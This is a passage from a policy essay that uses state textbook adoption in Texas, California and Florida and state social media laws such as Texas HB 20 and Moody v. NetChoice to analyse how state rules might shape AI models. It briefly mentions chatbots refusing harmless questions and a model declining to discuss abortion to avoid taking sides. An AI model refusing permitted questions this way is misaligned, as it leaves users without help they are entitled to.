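Developers can't practically pretrain a separate model for each state, but they can vary system prompts and filters by state. A state version made this way resembles the California cars of the 1980s, which had the same bodies as cars sold elsewhere but different exhaust equipment. Textbook publishers face a similar choice when they decide whether to print state editions. A rule that developers can satisfy with a prompt will probably affect only the version used in that state, while one that requires different training is more likely to affect the national model.

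Bradford's remaining condition, strict rules, works when meeting the strictest state's rule also satisfies the other states' rules, but not when the rules contradict each other. An Iowa shop may sell pork from a sow that had the 24 square feet California requires, so the theory doesn't have to account for cases where complying with one state's law breaks another's.

If Iowa banned pork from sows with more than 20 square feet of space, no pork chop could be legal in both Iowa and California, and packers could not satisfy both states by following the stricter rule. Most farms would follow California's rule because its market is larger, but their pork would be illegal in Iowa. Packers that could separate their supply would serve both states, and the rest would have to leave one. Non-divisibility, the inability to separate supply, spreads a standard when meeting one state's rule also satisfies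 the other's, but it makes companies leave a market when the rules contradict each other.

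## School textbooks under Texas and California

Textbooks are a closer precedent for AI models than cars or pork, because one state may require a passage that another dislikes. Texas and California, the two largest markets, buy from the same few publishers and have long disagreed about what textbooks should say on evolution, race, religion and sex. Publishers have at various times written separate books for different regions, sold one cautious book everywhere, and adapted a shared text for each big buyer.

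### How a state adopts a textbook

About 20 states, called adoption states, approve a list of textbooks for their public schools. In other states, such as Illinois and Arizona, each school district chooses its own books, which must still fit the state's curriculum standards for each subject and grade. Adoption is a purchasing condition, like those California and Idaho have considered for AI, but it applies to far more spending.

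The House Research Organization's *Fact or faction* (2002), a report for Texas legislators, describes how the process worked there:

1. At least two years before the scheduled adoption, the State Board of Education issued a proclamation, which called for bids and set out the required content.
2. Publishers declared their intention to bid and later submitted their books.
3. Review panels, made up mainly of teachers, checked each book against the curriculum standards and looked for errors.
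4. Members of the public raised objections at hearings, and publishers contested them or revised the text.
5. The elected board voted. It placed a book on the "conforming" list if the book covered every element of the standards, placed it on the "nonconforming" list if it covered at least half, or rejected it.

Texas paid for books on either list but covered at most 70% of the cost of any other book. Districts generally bought only conforming books, and a book usually stayed in use for eight years. A publisher whose book was not on the conforming list could therefore lose most of the state's business in that subject until the next round.

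California's governor appoints the state's board, which adopts books only for kindergarten through eighth grade. California also makes publishers offer their lowest price and restricts later increases. Publishers that pass such a review compete mainly on content, as Adukia and Harrison explain in *Separation of Church and State Curricula* (2026).

Officials can ask for more than the written rules require. In 1995 the Texas legislature limited the board to checking a book's physical quality, its coverage of the standards and its factual accuracy. Five years later the board reviewed first-grade reading books under a standard that called for passages in which a child could sound out "most" words. State staff had told publishers that "most" meant at least 51%, but the board insisted on 80%. The publishers added passages at no extra cost to the state. A word like "neutral" in an AI contract would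 give officials at least as much discretion over what it means.

Much of this bargaining is barely visible in the final rules. Education Week (2002) reported that during the 2002 review of history books, publishers changed their texts so often that Texas officials could not keep up and had to ask for written lists of the changes.

### Southern editions and the Civil War

Publishers avoided disputed subjects before states had formal lists. Joe Lockard's *Slavery, market censorship and US antebellum schoolbook publishing* reviewed the major school readers from the late eighteenth century to the Civil War and found that almost none mentioned slavery, although many of their editors opposed it. The few that discussed it sold poorly.

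After the Civil War, Southern authors wrote their own histories for the region's growing public schools. *The Mint Julep Consensus* (Bohan, Bradshaw and Morris, 2020) explains that most Southern states chose statewide textbook adoption over printing their own books. A state committee could then demand changes from a publisher or threaten to cancel its contract, and losing a contract could close a small firm. Advocates for the South counted lines to check that Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, appeared as often as Abraham Lincoln.

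Bohan and colleagues compared three Southern and three Northern textbooks from the late nineteenth century, and a national bestseller from 1936. Among other things, they examined how the books treated John Brown, the abolitionist who raided a federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry in 1859. An 1875 Northern book gave Brown 27.4% of its section on the causes of the war and presented the raid as a considered plan to free slaves. By 1899 another Northern author gave him 3.3% and called the raid the scheme of a madman. The Northern books also stopped mentioning the massacre of Black soldiers at Fort Pillow in 1864.

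In 1919 Mildred Rutherford, of the United Daughters of the Confederacy, published six tests for an acceptable history book. One was that schools should reject any book that said the South fought to keep its slaves. The 1936 bestseller, by the historian David Saville Muzzey, met four of the six tests, mostly by leaving things out. Even so, Southern groups campaigned against it in Virginia.

By then one cautious account had largely replaced the separate regional ones, and it favored the South. Southern committees would not accept the material that was left out, while Northern buyers would accept books without it. Black families, whose history the books omitted, had little say in either market. A product made to sell in every market reflects the objections of people who can block a sale, and they may not be the people it treats worst.

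The sample is small, however, and sales pressure does not explain everything. Many leading historians of the period, including William Dunning at Columbia University, taught a version of Reconstruction that suited the white South, so an author who followed the profession's view could also please Southern buyers.

The civil rights movement made that shared account harder to sustain. By the 1960s, at least one publisher was producing two versions of its books, an "integrated" one for the North and an all-white one for the South. An editor there called the Southern books "mint juleps", after the bourbon drink.

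### Evolution after the Scopes trial

In 1925 a Tennessee jury convicted the teacher John Scopes of breaking a state ban on teaching human evolution. Grabiner and Miller (1974), in *Effects of the Scopes Trial*, argued that biology textbooks then played down the subject "with almost nobody noticing". They left readers to decide how much blame belonged to publishers who put sales before quality, to politicians, to clergy, or to scientists who ignored high schools.

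State officials sometimes cut material from textbooks themselves. In December 1925, The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that Governor Miriam Ferguson of Texas had removed every reference to evolution from a biology textbook used in the state.

Publishers could sometimes satisfy a hostile state by changing a book's vocabulary and leaving the science in place. Textbook History, a website about old schoolbooks, traces changes in Truman Moon's well-known biology text. The word "evolution" had disappeared by the 1933 edition, but the pages on the subject, relabeled "racial development", grew from 17 in 1921 to 68. Moon had also replaced a portrait of Darwin with one of Louis Pasteur in 1924, a year before the Scopes trial. Another book, Textbook History reports, lost a reference to *On the Origin of Species* in 1925 but kept its material on natural selection, and Texas bought the 1932 reprint.

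Coverage of evolution across the market fell for about a decade after the trial and then rose until 1950, according to Textbook History (2009). It fell again in the 1950s. In the early 1960s the Biological Sciences Curriculum Study, a federally funded project, wrote new textbooks that gave evolution a central place, and commercial publishers modernized their own books to keep up. As with car exhaust, federal action did much to shape the product sold nationwide.

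### The national edition

The recovery did not last. Gerald Skoog, an education professor at Texas Tech University, measured the space given to evolution in 102 biology textbooks published between 1900 and 1982 and found a significant decline beginning in the 1970s (Heard, 1982, *Attention to Evolution in Textbooks Decreasing, Study Says*). He attributed the decline largely to publishers' response to renewed opposition to evolution, though some of the cuts were ordinary editing.

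Texas was the center of that opposition. Mel and Norma Gabler, a conservative Christian couple from a small Texas town, began reviewing textbooks in 1961 and testified at the state's hearings for decades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Norma Gabler, 84; influenced school textbooks across the nation*, they insisted that history books describe the American invasion of Grenada as a "rescue". They also found hundreds of errors in ten approved history books, for which Texas fined publishers almost $1 million in 1992. Groups on the left used the same hearings, and Education Week (1982) lists the National Organization for Women among the regular objectors.

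A Texas rule from 1974 required any textbook that covered evolution to present it as "only one of several explanations" of human origins. *Texas Reviews Evolution Rule* (Howard, 1983) reports that publishers said they could not print an edition for Texas alone, so changes made for Texas tended to go into the books they sold everywhere. The civil liberties group People for the American Way found the Texas disclaimer on evolution in books in several other states. It also calculated that the 1981 edition of *Modern Biology*, a leading high school text, contained 6,000 fewer words on evolution than earlier editions, but the publisher declined to comment.

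Texas did not have the largest share of the market. Bridgman (1984), in *Texas Board's Darwin Vote Said Misreported*, gives the shares of national sales:

| State | Share of national textbook sales |
|---|---|
| California | 8.14% |
| New York | 7.17% |
| Illinois | 6.43% |
| Texas | 6.37% |

Texas had more influence than these figures suggest because the state made one large purchase. It spent $64 million in 1982, and one vote in Austin could decide whether a book was eligible for that money.

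Donald Eklund, of the publishers' trade association, denied that a state of this size could set national content, saying that publishers do not "throw away 94 percent of the market" for the other 6 percent. But a publisher that shortens a chapter keeps most of that 94 percent. By the earlier formula, cutting evolution to stay in Texas was profitable as long as it drove away less than about one sixteenth of the publisher's business. Districts in other states were less likely to notice a missing passage than an offensive one, which might lead them to reject the book.

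California then pushed in the opposite direction. In September 1985, the year after Texas repealed its evolution rule, California's board of education rejected a whole group of science textbooks for avoiding evolution and human reproduction. Bill Honig, the state's schools superintendent, said California was "establishing a policy for the rest of the country", according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Board of Education Rejects New Science Books*.

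*California Requires More Revisions From 6 Textbook Publishers* (Bridgman, 1985) reports one publisher's view that California's demands would force some firms to produce a separate version for the state. So separate editions were possible in the 1980s if a state's demands and budget were large enough. The state board accepted eight revised science series, according to *California State Board Accepts 8 Modified Science-Text Series* (Fallon, 1986). Kevin Padian, a paleontologist at Berkeley, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Revised Texts Inadequate on Evolution, Scientists Say* that the books "still have a lot of garbage".

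The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, says that textbooks of the early 1990s covered the subject more fully than any since the late 1960s. It attributes this to both states asking for such coverage, California in its curriculum framework and Texas in a requirement for biology books adopted in 1990.

### Pressure from left and right

California's social content standards, in place since the 1970s, also govern how textbooks portray people. Books must show men and women in a variety of roles and include the contributions of different ethnic groups. They must not contain material that reflects adversely on people because of their race, sex or religion. The law also calls for books that encourage thrift, fire prevention and the humane treatment of animals. Publishers could meet most of these rules and Texas's demands in one book, because a chapter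 can praise free enterprise and also picture a woman scientist.

In *The Language Police* (2003), Diane Ravitch, a historian of education, reported that publishers responded to these demands by writing internal "bias and sensitivity" guidelines that told authors and editors what to avoid. Critics on the right tended to object to subjects, such as evolution, witchcraft or children who defy their parents, while critics on the left tended to object to words and images they considered stereotyped. Publishers accepted many objections from both sides and removed the disputed material before any state reviewed it.

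Test makers worked under similar guidelines. Ravitch described how a review panel for a proposed national reading test rejected a true story about a blind man who climbed a mountain. The reviewers thought the story disadvantaged children who lived far from mountains and implied that blindness made climbing harder. No state law banned such a story. Once a company keeps a list of things that might offend someone, its staff have little reason to take a risk on any single passage. Chatbots that refuse harmless questions may reflect a similar caution.

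The national edition could also grow longer. If Texas and California required different topics and neither objected to the other's, a publisher could include both. A book written to meet many sets of requirements can therefore be crowded as well as overly cautious. In 2009 Indiana's state board complained that standard social studies textbooks were packed with facts and told no story.

### Houghton Mifflin's California gamble

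*Texas and California Plan Joint Adoption Of Science Textbooks* (West, 1991) reports that by 1990 the two states together spent about $378 million a year on textbooks and made up 19.4% of the national market. They planned to use that buying power by agreeing on common content for seventh-grade science books in 1994. Publishers doubted that the states could agree. In 1989 California had required science books to cover evolution, while the Texas board had voted for discussion of evolution "and other reliable theories". An executive at one publisher pointed out that its California book was already in color proofs.

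Houghton Mifflin's social studies series tested how far California could lead the market alone. In 1987 California adopted a new social studies plan that put far more emphasis on history and on the contributions of different ethnic and religious groups. Houghton Mifflin, which had no social studies textbooks on the market, wrote a series to fit the plan. In October 1990 California adopted the series for every grade it covered and approved only one competing book, for eighth grade. Observers predicted that the rest of the industry would follow.

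Viadero (1992), in *In Two Years Since Calif. Adoption, Record Mixed for Firm's History Texts*, looked at the sales. In California the series dominated. Only 21 of 1,012 districts applied for permission to buy something else, although these included Los Angeles and Oakland, and schools ordered 450,000 copies of the sixth-grade books. Elsewhere the results varied:

- In Texas, the publisher's high school history books won about a fifth of orders in their subjects.
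- In North Carolina, the state approved the high school books but rejected the elementary series because it did not fit the state's sequence of topics.
- In Georgia, only 2 of the first 82 districts to order chose the series.
- In New Mexico, the publisher did not submit the elementary books, because it feared controversy. Conservative activists there considered them slightly "un-American".

Industry critic Gilbert Sewall of the American Textbook Council estimated the publisher's share outside California at 10%. A rival series with a conventional structure had more than 60% of the market, according to its own publisher. These were early figures, and several large states had not yet chosen their textbooks.

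Still, California's experience counts against a simple version of the largest-market claim. The state had about 11% of national sales and could get a publisher to build a series around its wishes, but it could not make other states buy the result. Bradford's theory concerns rules that firms find cheaper to follow everywhere. Here, a competitor was ready to sell the other states the kind of book they already liked. An AI developer that built its national model around California's preferences could face the same problem if another developer offered an alternative that users elsewhere preferred.

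Texas still had much of its influence over textbooks in the mid-1990s. *Texas Debates 'Open Market' For Textbooks* (Diegmueller, 1995) reports Sewall's view that the leading American history textbooks were mainly those Texas had adopted in 1991. The publishers' lobbyist in Texas warned that if the state gave up its common purchasing schedule, publishers might write their books for another state and decide that revising them for Texas was not worth the money.

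### The 2010 dispute over Texas's influence

In 2010 the Texas board revised its social studies standards. The board's conservative majority wanted more emphasis on how Judeo-Christian ideas influenced the nation's founders, and newspapers warned that children everywhere would soon read Texas's version of history. Jay Diskey, who led the school division of the publishers' association, called this an "urban myth".

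Diskey and other industry figures gave two main reasons in The Texas Tribune's *The Textbook Myth*. From the mid-1990s, more states wrote detailed curriculum standards and tested students on them, so publishers had to adapt their books. Printing technology also made it cheaper to produce several versions, which improved divisibility, in the sense used earlier. David Anderson, a lobbyist and former publishing executive, said publishers now started with a core national narrative and edited it for each market. If Texas was controversial, he said, a firm could customize the book for Texas and "un-customize it for the Midwest".

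Small states could benefit too. *Experts*, an Associated Press report published in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, noted that some publishers had added material to meet the standards of Idaho, which had 279,000 public school students compared with Texas's 4.8 million. Publishers also had a commercial reason to keep Texas's most disputed ideas out of other editions, because California lawmakers were proposing to search new textbooks for signs of Texas's standards.

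Critics replied that customization still cost money. Lee Wilson, who ran an educational publishing company, said in *Texas' Clout Over Textbooks Could Shift With Market* (Robelen, 2010) that preparing a book for a big Texas or California adoption could cost tens of millions of dollars. He said that book then became "the bones" of what the publisher offered other states, to be modified but not rewritten from scratch. An Indiana education official had seen the limits of customization in mathematics books, none of which fully covered the state's standards.

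Both accounts can be true of the same book. A publisher can easily replace a paragraph, so a Texas passage on the founders need not appear in Ohio. The order of chapters, the choice of main events and the general level of detail are much more expensive to change, so a large early buyer can still influence those parts of the book for everyone else. The date of the shift is also less clear than Diskey suggested. The House Research Organization still reported in 2002 that publishers generally found it uneconomical to make separate versions for the three biggest adoption states, Texas, California and Florida.

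State editions did not end the pressure to omit material. The Texas board had rejected proposals to add the feminist writer Betty Friedan to the standards. A publisher could still include her, but Anderson doubted that any district would refuse a book for omitting her, while an irritated board member might vote against a book that included her. Adapting a book for Texas therefore meant leaving out some material that was not explicitly banned.

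### How different are the two states' books?

In January 2020, *New York Times* reporter Dana Goldstein published a comparison of eight American history textbooks widely used in California and Texas. The books came in pairs with the same publisher, title and credited authors, but the contents differed by state. Goldstein read about 4,800 pages, mostly for eighth and eleventh grade, and examined the changes that state reviewers had requested.

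According to KERA News' *What Students Learn About American History Varies By State* (2020), each of these editions began as a national version, usually written by academics. The publisher then customized it for a state or large district without involving the authors. State or district reviewers suggested further changes, and the publisher revised the book again before selling it.

McGraw Hill's annotated Bill of Rights in California had a note saying that courts had allowed some gun regulations under the Second Amendment. The same space in the Texas edition was blank. In chapters on the growth of suburbs in the 1950s, California's books covered housing discrimination against Black families, while Texas's books attributed the move out of cities to crime and congestion, as Goldstein explained in Texas Public Radio's *Analysis Finds Big Differences In School Textbooks In States With Differing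 Politics* (2020).

Many of the differences followed from state law. A 2011 California act requires schools to teach the history of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender Americans, and publishers wrote thousands of words for the California editions that did not appear in the Texas ones. Texas law calls for schools to teach the benefits of free enterprise, and the Texas editions portrayed industrialists such as Andrew Carnegie more favorably. In KPBS's *The History You Learn May Depend On Where You Live* (2020), Goldstein also criticized both states' books for not being frank enough about how many of the founders owned slaves.

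Content that a state requires can stay in classrooms after the requirement ends. In 2010 members of the Texas board compromised on the Harlem Renaissance, the Black cultural movement of the 1920s, by asking that students learn its "positives and negatives". In response, publishers added criticism of the movement's writers. Texas later dropped the requirement, but Goldstein expected schools to keep using the 2016 books for a decade or more.

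Goldstein chose passages where politics was likely to matter, while Anjali Adukia and Emileigh Harrison analyzed whole books in their 2026 study, which also describes the adoption rules. They digitized 261 reading, science and social studies textbooks for third and fifth grade, used between 1980 and 2022. These included public school books from Texas and California and books from three conservative Christian publishers. They converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the collections were.

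The Texas and California books were much closer to each other than either group was to the Christian publishers' books. Some pairs were nearly identical. When Adukia and Harrison looked only at pages on disputed topics, such as slavery or immigration, they found no statistically significant difference between the two states. Over time, the states' social studies books grew more similar, while their science books grew less similar. California adopted a set of national science standards in 2013 that Texas did not adopt.

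These results do not refute Goldstein's. Younger children's books contain less about disputed subjects, and evolution appeared on fewer than 100 pages in each collection. A measure of average meaning also scores two chapters as nearly identical if they differ only in one paragraph on housing discrimination, even though that paragraph is what the states disagree about. Comparing state versions of an AI model by their average answers will have the same problem.

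History textbooks in Texas and California also treated climate change similarly, despite the states' very different politics. According to Stanford PACS's *What do history textbooks teach teens about climate change*, a Stanford study of 30 popular textbooks found that the books in both states tended to emphasize controversy about climate science and to invite students to treat rapid warming as a matter of opinion.

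### The "safe union"

Adukia and Harrison explain the similarity with a simple model of what a publisher puts in its national edition. For each state *g*, let *R<sub>g</sub>* be the topics the state requires and *B<sub>g</sub>* the topics it bans or effectively disallows. An edition for that state must contain everything in *R<sub>g</sub>* and nothing in *B<sub>g</sub>*. Each separate edition has a fixed cost. If that cost is high enough, the national edition *A* will contain at least

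**A ⊇ (all topics required by any state) − (all topics banned by any state)**

Under the "safe union", a textbook's national edition includes lessons that at least one state requires and no state bans. Suppose Texas requires a lesson on free enterprise, which no state bans, and California requires one on gay history, which Texas effectively disallows. The national edition will include free enterprise and leave out gay history, which the publisher will add only to the California edition.

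Under this model, one state's rules can change the textbooks used in other states. A topic that one state requires can spread to other states' books, and a topic that an influential state disfavors can disappear from books in states that would have allowed it. Similarly, a common-denominator AI model might include extra disclosures and warnings from several states and omit subjects that any of them disfavors.

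To test whether one state's requirements spread to the other's textbooks, Adukia and Harrison found periods in which only one of the two states revised its standards for a subject. They listed the new words in the revised standards, such as "abolitionist" and "pollution" in social studies, and counted them in each state's next set of books. Books in the state that revised its standards gained 16 of these words per 1,000, while books in the other state gained 2.3, about a seventh as many. They observed no changes in California's standards, so the estimate appears to reflect Texas's influence on California.

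The spillover estimates for reading and social studies are imprecise, and the study detected no spillover in science, where the states' standards had diverged. New vocabulary is also a weak guide to values, since the science list included words like "diet" and "digital". The estimates fit Wilson's description of a shared skeleton better than the idea that one state dictates the national text.

The evidence that disfavored topics disappear is weaker. Only one page in all the elementary books from both states discussed gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people as a topic, and it was in a California third-grade book published after the 2011 law. California had never banned the subject, but publishers left it out until the state required it. Pressure from Texas may explain this, but publishers could also have expected objections within California or considered the subject unsuitable for eight-year-olds.

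### Florida's rejections

Florida, the third big adoption state, showed how quickly publishers could now revise a book. In April 2022 its education department rejected 54 of the 132 mathematics textbooks submitted, saying that 42 contained prohibited topics or teaching strategies the state had not requested. Officials cited critical race theory, a body of scholarship on how law and institutions sustain racism, and social-emotional learning, which teaches children to manage feelings and work with others.

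Publishers stayed in Florida, and within weeks several had revised their books and the state had approved more than a dozen of them. In its 2023 social studies review, Florida likewise approved only 19 of 101 books at first but accepted 66 after negotiations. Publishers removed a passage about the Black Lives Matter protests, for instance, and advice to parents on discussing athletes who kneel during the national anthem. Digital files made such changes cheap, and a publisher could keep the original wording for other states.

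Some publishers removed more than Florida wanted. Studies Weekly, which makes social studies lessons for young children, revised its Rosa Parks lesson for the Florida review. An earlier version explained that Parks was told to give up her bus seat because of the color of her skin. The new one kept the order to move but left out race. The state education department responded that a publisher that avoided race could not meet Florida's requirement to teach African American history. In trying to comply with a vague prohibition, the company had nearly violated a separate requirement.

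A single edition for all states would have spread that omission across the country. The publisher had prepared a separate version for Florida, so the damage was easier to contain. But Florida could also ask for changes more freely when buyers in other states did not have to accept them. Cheap state editions protect other states from one state's demands, but they also give publishers one less reason to resist those demands.

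### Texas writes its own lessons

Texas had meanwhile become less dependent on publishers. A 2009 law let the state offer districts state-owned textbooks for free, and from 2011 districts could spend state money on suitable materials outside the approved list. These changes weakened the board's control over what schools bought and allowed the state to supply textbooks itself.

In 2023 Texas lawmakers directed the state education agency to develop its own teaching materials. The resulting materials, Bluebonnet Learning, include reading lessons for kindergarten through fifth grade that draw heavily on the Bible. The agency based these lessons partly on ones it had licensed from Amplify, a commercial publisher. The board approved Bluebonnet by 8 votes to 7 in November 2024. More than 100 people testified at a meeting before the vote, according to The Forward's *Texas wants to teach kindergarteners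 about religion*.

Critics said the lessons were unbalanced. The Baker Institute (2024), a policy center at Rice University in Houston, agreed that public schools should teach about religion but argued that they must do so in a balanced way, without promoting one faith. It later noted that more than a third of Americans belong to a non-Christian religion or have no religious affiliation (Baker Institute, 2025). Supporters answered that children need to know Bible stories to understand Western art and literature.

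A national publisher would have struggled to sell these lessons in California and would have needed a separate Texas edition to include them. Texas wrote the lessons itself, so it did not have to persuade a company to do so, but it took on the development cost and legal risk. A state that could not get the AI model it wanted from a national developer might likewise adapt an open model for its schools or agencies, though it would then have to test and maintain that model.

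Texas offers districts up to $60 per student a year to use Bluebonnet, but does not require them to use it. Schools began using the lessons in the 2025–26 school year. A curriculum director said in Raw Story's *Right-wing gets bloody nose as Texas schools reject Bible-themed curriculum* that Conroe, a district with 73,000 students, chose them because its teachers were spending long hours assembling reading lessons from different sources. Other Texas districts turned the lessons down.

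Communities within California disagree too. In 2023, Temecula's school board rejected a state-approved social studies program because of material on Harvey Milk, a gay politician, and gave way only under pressure from the governor. An AI model set to Texas's or California's preferences would also have to serve many people who reject the values of that state's government.

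## Social media laws in Texas, Florida, California and New York

Textbook publishers usually made the changes state boards asked for, but when states began to regulate social media in 2021, the largest companies sued. They were in much the same position as AI developers are now. Facebook and YouTube each had one national moderation policy for removing, demoting or labelling users' posts, and states disagreed about what the rules should be.

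### What the four laws require

Texas passed House Bill 20, *Relating to censorship of or certain other interference with digital expression*, in September 2021. The act bars platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States from "censoring" a user or a post because of viewpoint. Censoring includes removing a post or showing it to fewer people. Platforms may still take down unlawful speech, direct incitement to crime, and specific threats of violence against people because of traits such as race or religion.

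HB 20 also requires a platform to publish its content policy and, twice a year, a count of the posts it acted against under each rule. The platform must tell users why it removed their posts and answer their appeals within 14 weekdays.

Florida passed its law a few months earlier, mainly to protect particular speakers. The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7072* (2021) prohibits platforms from banning candidates for office during a campaign, with fines of up to $250,000 a day. Platforms also may not remove or hide a large news organization's work because of its content. For other users, platforms can choose their own standards but must publish them and apply them "in a consistent manner".

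California's AB 587, signed in September 2022, requires large platforms to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether the terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how often the platform acted against posts in each category.

New York passed its Hateful Conduct Law in June 2022, after a racist gunman killed ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. The law requires social networks to give users a way to report posts that vilify or humiliate a group, to publish a policy on how they will respond, and to reply to each person who complains. In December 2024 the state added the Stop Hiding Hate Act, which closely follows California's AB 587.

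The laws differ most clearly in how they treat a post that is racist but legal:

| Law | May a platform remove the post for its viewpoint? | What else must it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 20 | No | Explain removals and hear appeals |
| Florida SB 7072 | Not if a large news organization posted it; otherwise yes, if it treats users consistently | Publish its standards and notify the user |
| California AB 587 | Yes | Report its rules and actions to the state |
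| New York's 2022 law | Yes | Accept complaints and answer them |

### Could one policy satisfy all four?

*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) contrasts the "anticensorship" laws of Texas and Florida with California's and New York's efforts to make platforms moderate. The political aims are opposed, but the legal mandates mostly overlap, in the sense used earlier, because neither California's AB 587 nor New York's 2022 law orders a platform to remove a lawful post. A platform could leave up every lawful opinion, tell California that it has no policy on hate speech, and answer each complaint from New York by explaining that it does not act on viewpoint.

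Florida's ranking rules are the biggest obstacle to a single policy for all four states. A platform may not use ranking algorithms on posts by or about a candidate, so such a policy would probably need a chronological feed, at least for election news. Even that might not satisfy the law, which the judge in the Florida case called "literally impossible" to obey, according to Masnick and Gellis in *Ccia stories*.

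Such a policy would also make the product much worse. The Supreme Court later listed posts that HB 20 would bar platforms from disfavoring, including ones that support Nazi ideology, encourage teenagers to kill themselves or recommend phony cures. Many users and advertisers would leave a service full of such material, so *q* in the earlier formula, the share of revenue lost wherever the restricted product is sold, would be high.

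Texas's solicitor general said a platform could also comply by removing every post about Al-Qaeda, for or against, because it would then be treating both viewpoints alike. The publishers similarly drop disputed topics, and an AI model can avoid taking a side on abortion by declining to discuss it. But Florida bars platforms from removing news organizations' reports because of their content, so this approach would not work for those reports.

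HB 20 also lets a platform help users block material at their own request. A company could therefore leave hate speech in its standard feed and offer users an optional filter. However, the filter would have to identify hate speech, and the companies' lawyers say it is unclear whether labelling a post for this purpose would count as censorship.

### HB 20's clause on location

HB 20 seems to prevent companies from avoiding its rules by leaving Texas or making a separate version for the state. It prohibits censoring anyone because of "a user's geographic location in this state or any part of this state". Since censoring includes denying equal access, a platform that switched off its service in Texas or gave Texans an inferior version could arguably break the law.

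Two trade associations that represent large internet companies, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued to block the act. In their *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), they argue that the clause forces companies to do business in Texas, and that no state has that power under the Commerce Clause and other limits on regulating activity beyond a state's borders.

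A court could interpret the clause more narrowly. The words "any part of this state" suggest that a company may not serve Dallas while refusing to serve El Paso, but that would not necessarily stop it from leaving Texas altogether. The act also limits its own reach to what the Constitution permits, which gives judges a reason to prefer the narrower reading. The Supreme Court decided the case on free speech grounds and did not rule on the location clause.

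Platforms would have had difficulty limiting a version that gave users more freedom to Texas. According to the Fifth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, the act protects users who live or do business in the state, or who share or receive expression there. A post written in Oregon is therefore covered if Texans can read it. A developer could limit a version of a model to one state more easily than a platform could limit a public feed, because a chatbot usually answers one person at a time.

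### Moody v. NetChoice

Federal judges blocked the main parts of both laws in 2021. On appeal, the Eleventh Circuit kept most of Florida's law on hold, while the Fifth Circuit upheld Texas's law, HB 20, by 2–1. Earlier, in May 2022, the Fifth Circuit had lifted the block on HB 20 in an unexplained one-sentence order, which left Texas free to enforce the law until the Supreme Court restored the block about three weeks later.

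On July 1, 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both appeals courts' judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice*. All nine justices agreed on that outcome, and a majority of five fully supported Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. Kagan wrote that a platform, like a newspaper editor, expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show and in what order, even if it rejects only a few.

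Texas had defended HB 20 as a way to balance the opinions on feeds that its officials thought were biased against conservatives. Kagan replied that a state may not decide for private speakers "what counts as the right balance". Texas was therefore unlikely to succeed in applying the act to Facebook's News Feed or YouTube's homepage.

The Court still sent both cases back. NetChoice and CCIA had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a whole law rather than one use of it. To win, they had to show that each law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its legitimate ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that neither appeals court had examined the full range of uses. The parties had focused on the main feeds and said little about services such as private messages.

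In 2021 the U.S. District Court in Texas relied on the associations' filings when it listed the services HB 20 covered, and the list included WhatsApp, a messaging app. The associations' 2025 complaint names six services with public feeds. Its narrower claim challenges the act only as it applies to such feeds and excludes private messaging.

The reach of Kagan's reasoning is uncertain. Justice Samuel Alito called most of it "nonbinding dicta", remarks that lower courts need not follow (Hudson, 2024, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*). The Court did not decide how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behavior and applies no standards of its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. A developer that deliberately trains a model toward certain judgments probably has a stronger claim to protection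 than one that cannot explain its model's answers. xAI relied on *Moody* when it sued Colorado.

Goldman (2024) predicted that a final answer was probably years away. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, and in June 2026 he refused to decide it without a trial. MLex's *Florida loses bid for summary judgment against challenge to social media law* (2026) reports that Hinkle found the law was based on viewpoint and aimed at the platforms' supposed liberal bias. The court had set a trial for September 8, according to Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026*.

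The Texas case has moved more slowly. The associations filed their new complaint in January 2025, when the provisions they challenged were still blocked, and CCIA (2025) submitted a brief that August on which services and activities HB 20 covers. Meanwhile, a Texas senator proposed tightening the act with *S.B. No. 1626* (Texas Legislature, 2025), which would stop platforms from using their own commentary to make a post less visible because of its viewpoint.

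### The suits against California and New York

X, formerly Twitter, challenged California's AB 587 in September 2023. A trial judge refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for X a year later. It held that requiring reports on hate speech and similar categories probably violated the First Amendment, because it made a company state its opinion on what counts as hateful or extreme. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements and to pay about $345,000 toward X's legal fees. The requirement to publish terms of service remained in force.

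The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and two platforms, Rumble and Locals, challenged New York's Hateful Conduct Law, and a federal judge blocked it in February 2023. In August 2025 the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court whether the law requires platforms to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct in their own policies. If the law only requires a complaint form and a policy of the platform's choosing, the state has a much stronger defense. X sued over a separate New York law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act, in June 2025.

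The same First Amendment arguments help platforms resist both Texas and New York. X is one of the services named in the suit against HB 20, and it also sued over the reporting laws in California and New York. Rumble is too small for HB 20 to cover, and the associations' complaint lists it among the sites whose moderation Texas prefers, but it still objected when New York asked it to answer complaints. Mei sees this as a problem with the doctrine, because courts that treat moderation as editorial judgment can strike down almost any state's attempt to regulate it.

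An AI developer might use the same argument against both a state that requires neutrality and one that requires safeguards against bias. The argument would be weaker against a condition on state purchases, because a state has more freedom to choose what it buys than to control what a private company publishes.

### What the platforms did

No large platform is known to have created a separate moderation policy for Texas or Florida, even while HB 20 was briefly in force. Platforms had little reason to create one while courts kept the laws on hold, so their experience does not show whether state-by-state moderation would have been too expensive.

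The companies' 2025 complaint challenges HB 20's viewpoint rule and its system of notices and appeals, but not the requirements to publish a policy and report twice a year. A report takes some staff time, while the viewpoint rule would change what every user sees and the appeals system would require explanations for millions of removals. In California, too, other large platforms filed their reports while X went to court.

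Trade associations also made lawsuits cheaper for each company. If ten companies share the cost equally, each pays a tenth of *K*, the cost of the suit in the earlier formula. Cost sharing and an early order blocking the law together let platforms keep one national policy for years without winning a final judgment.

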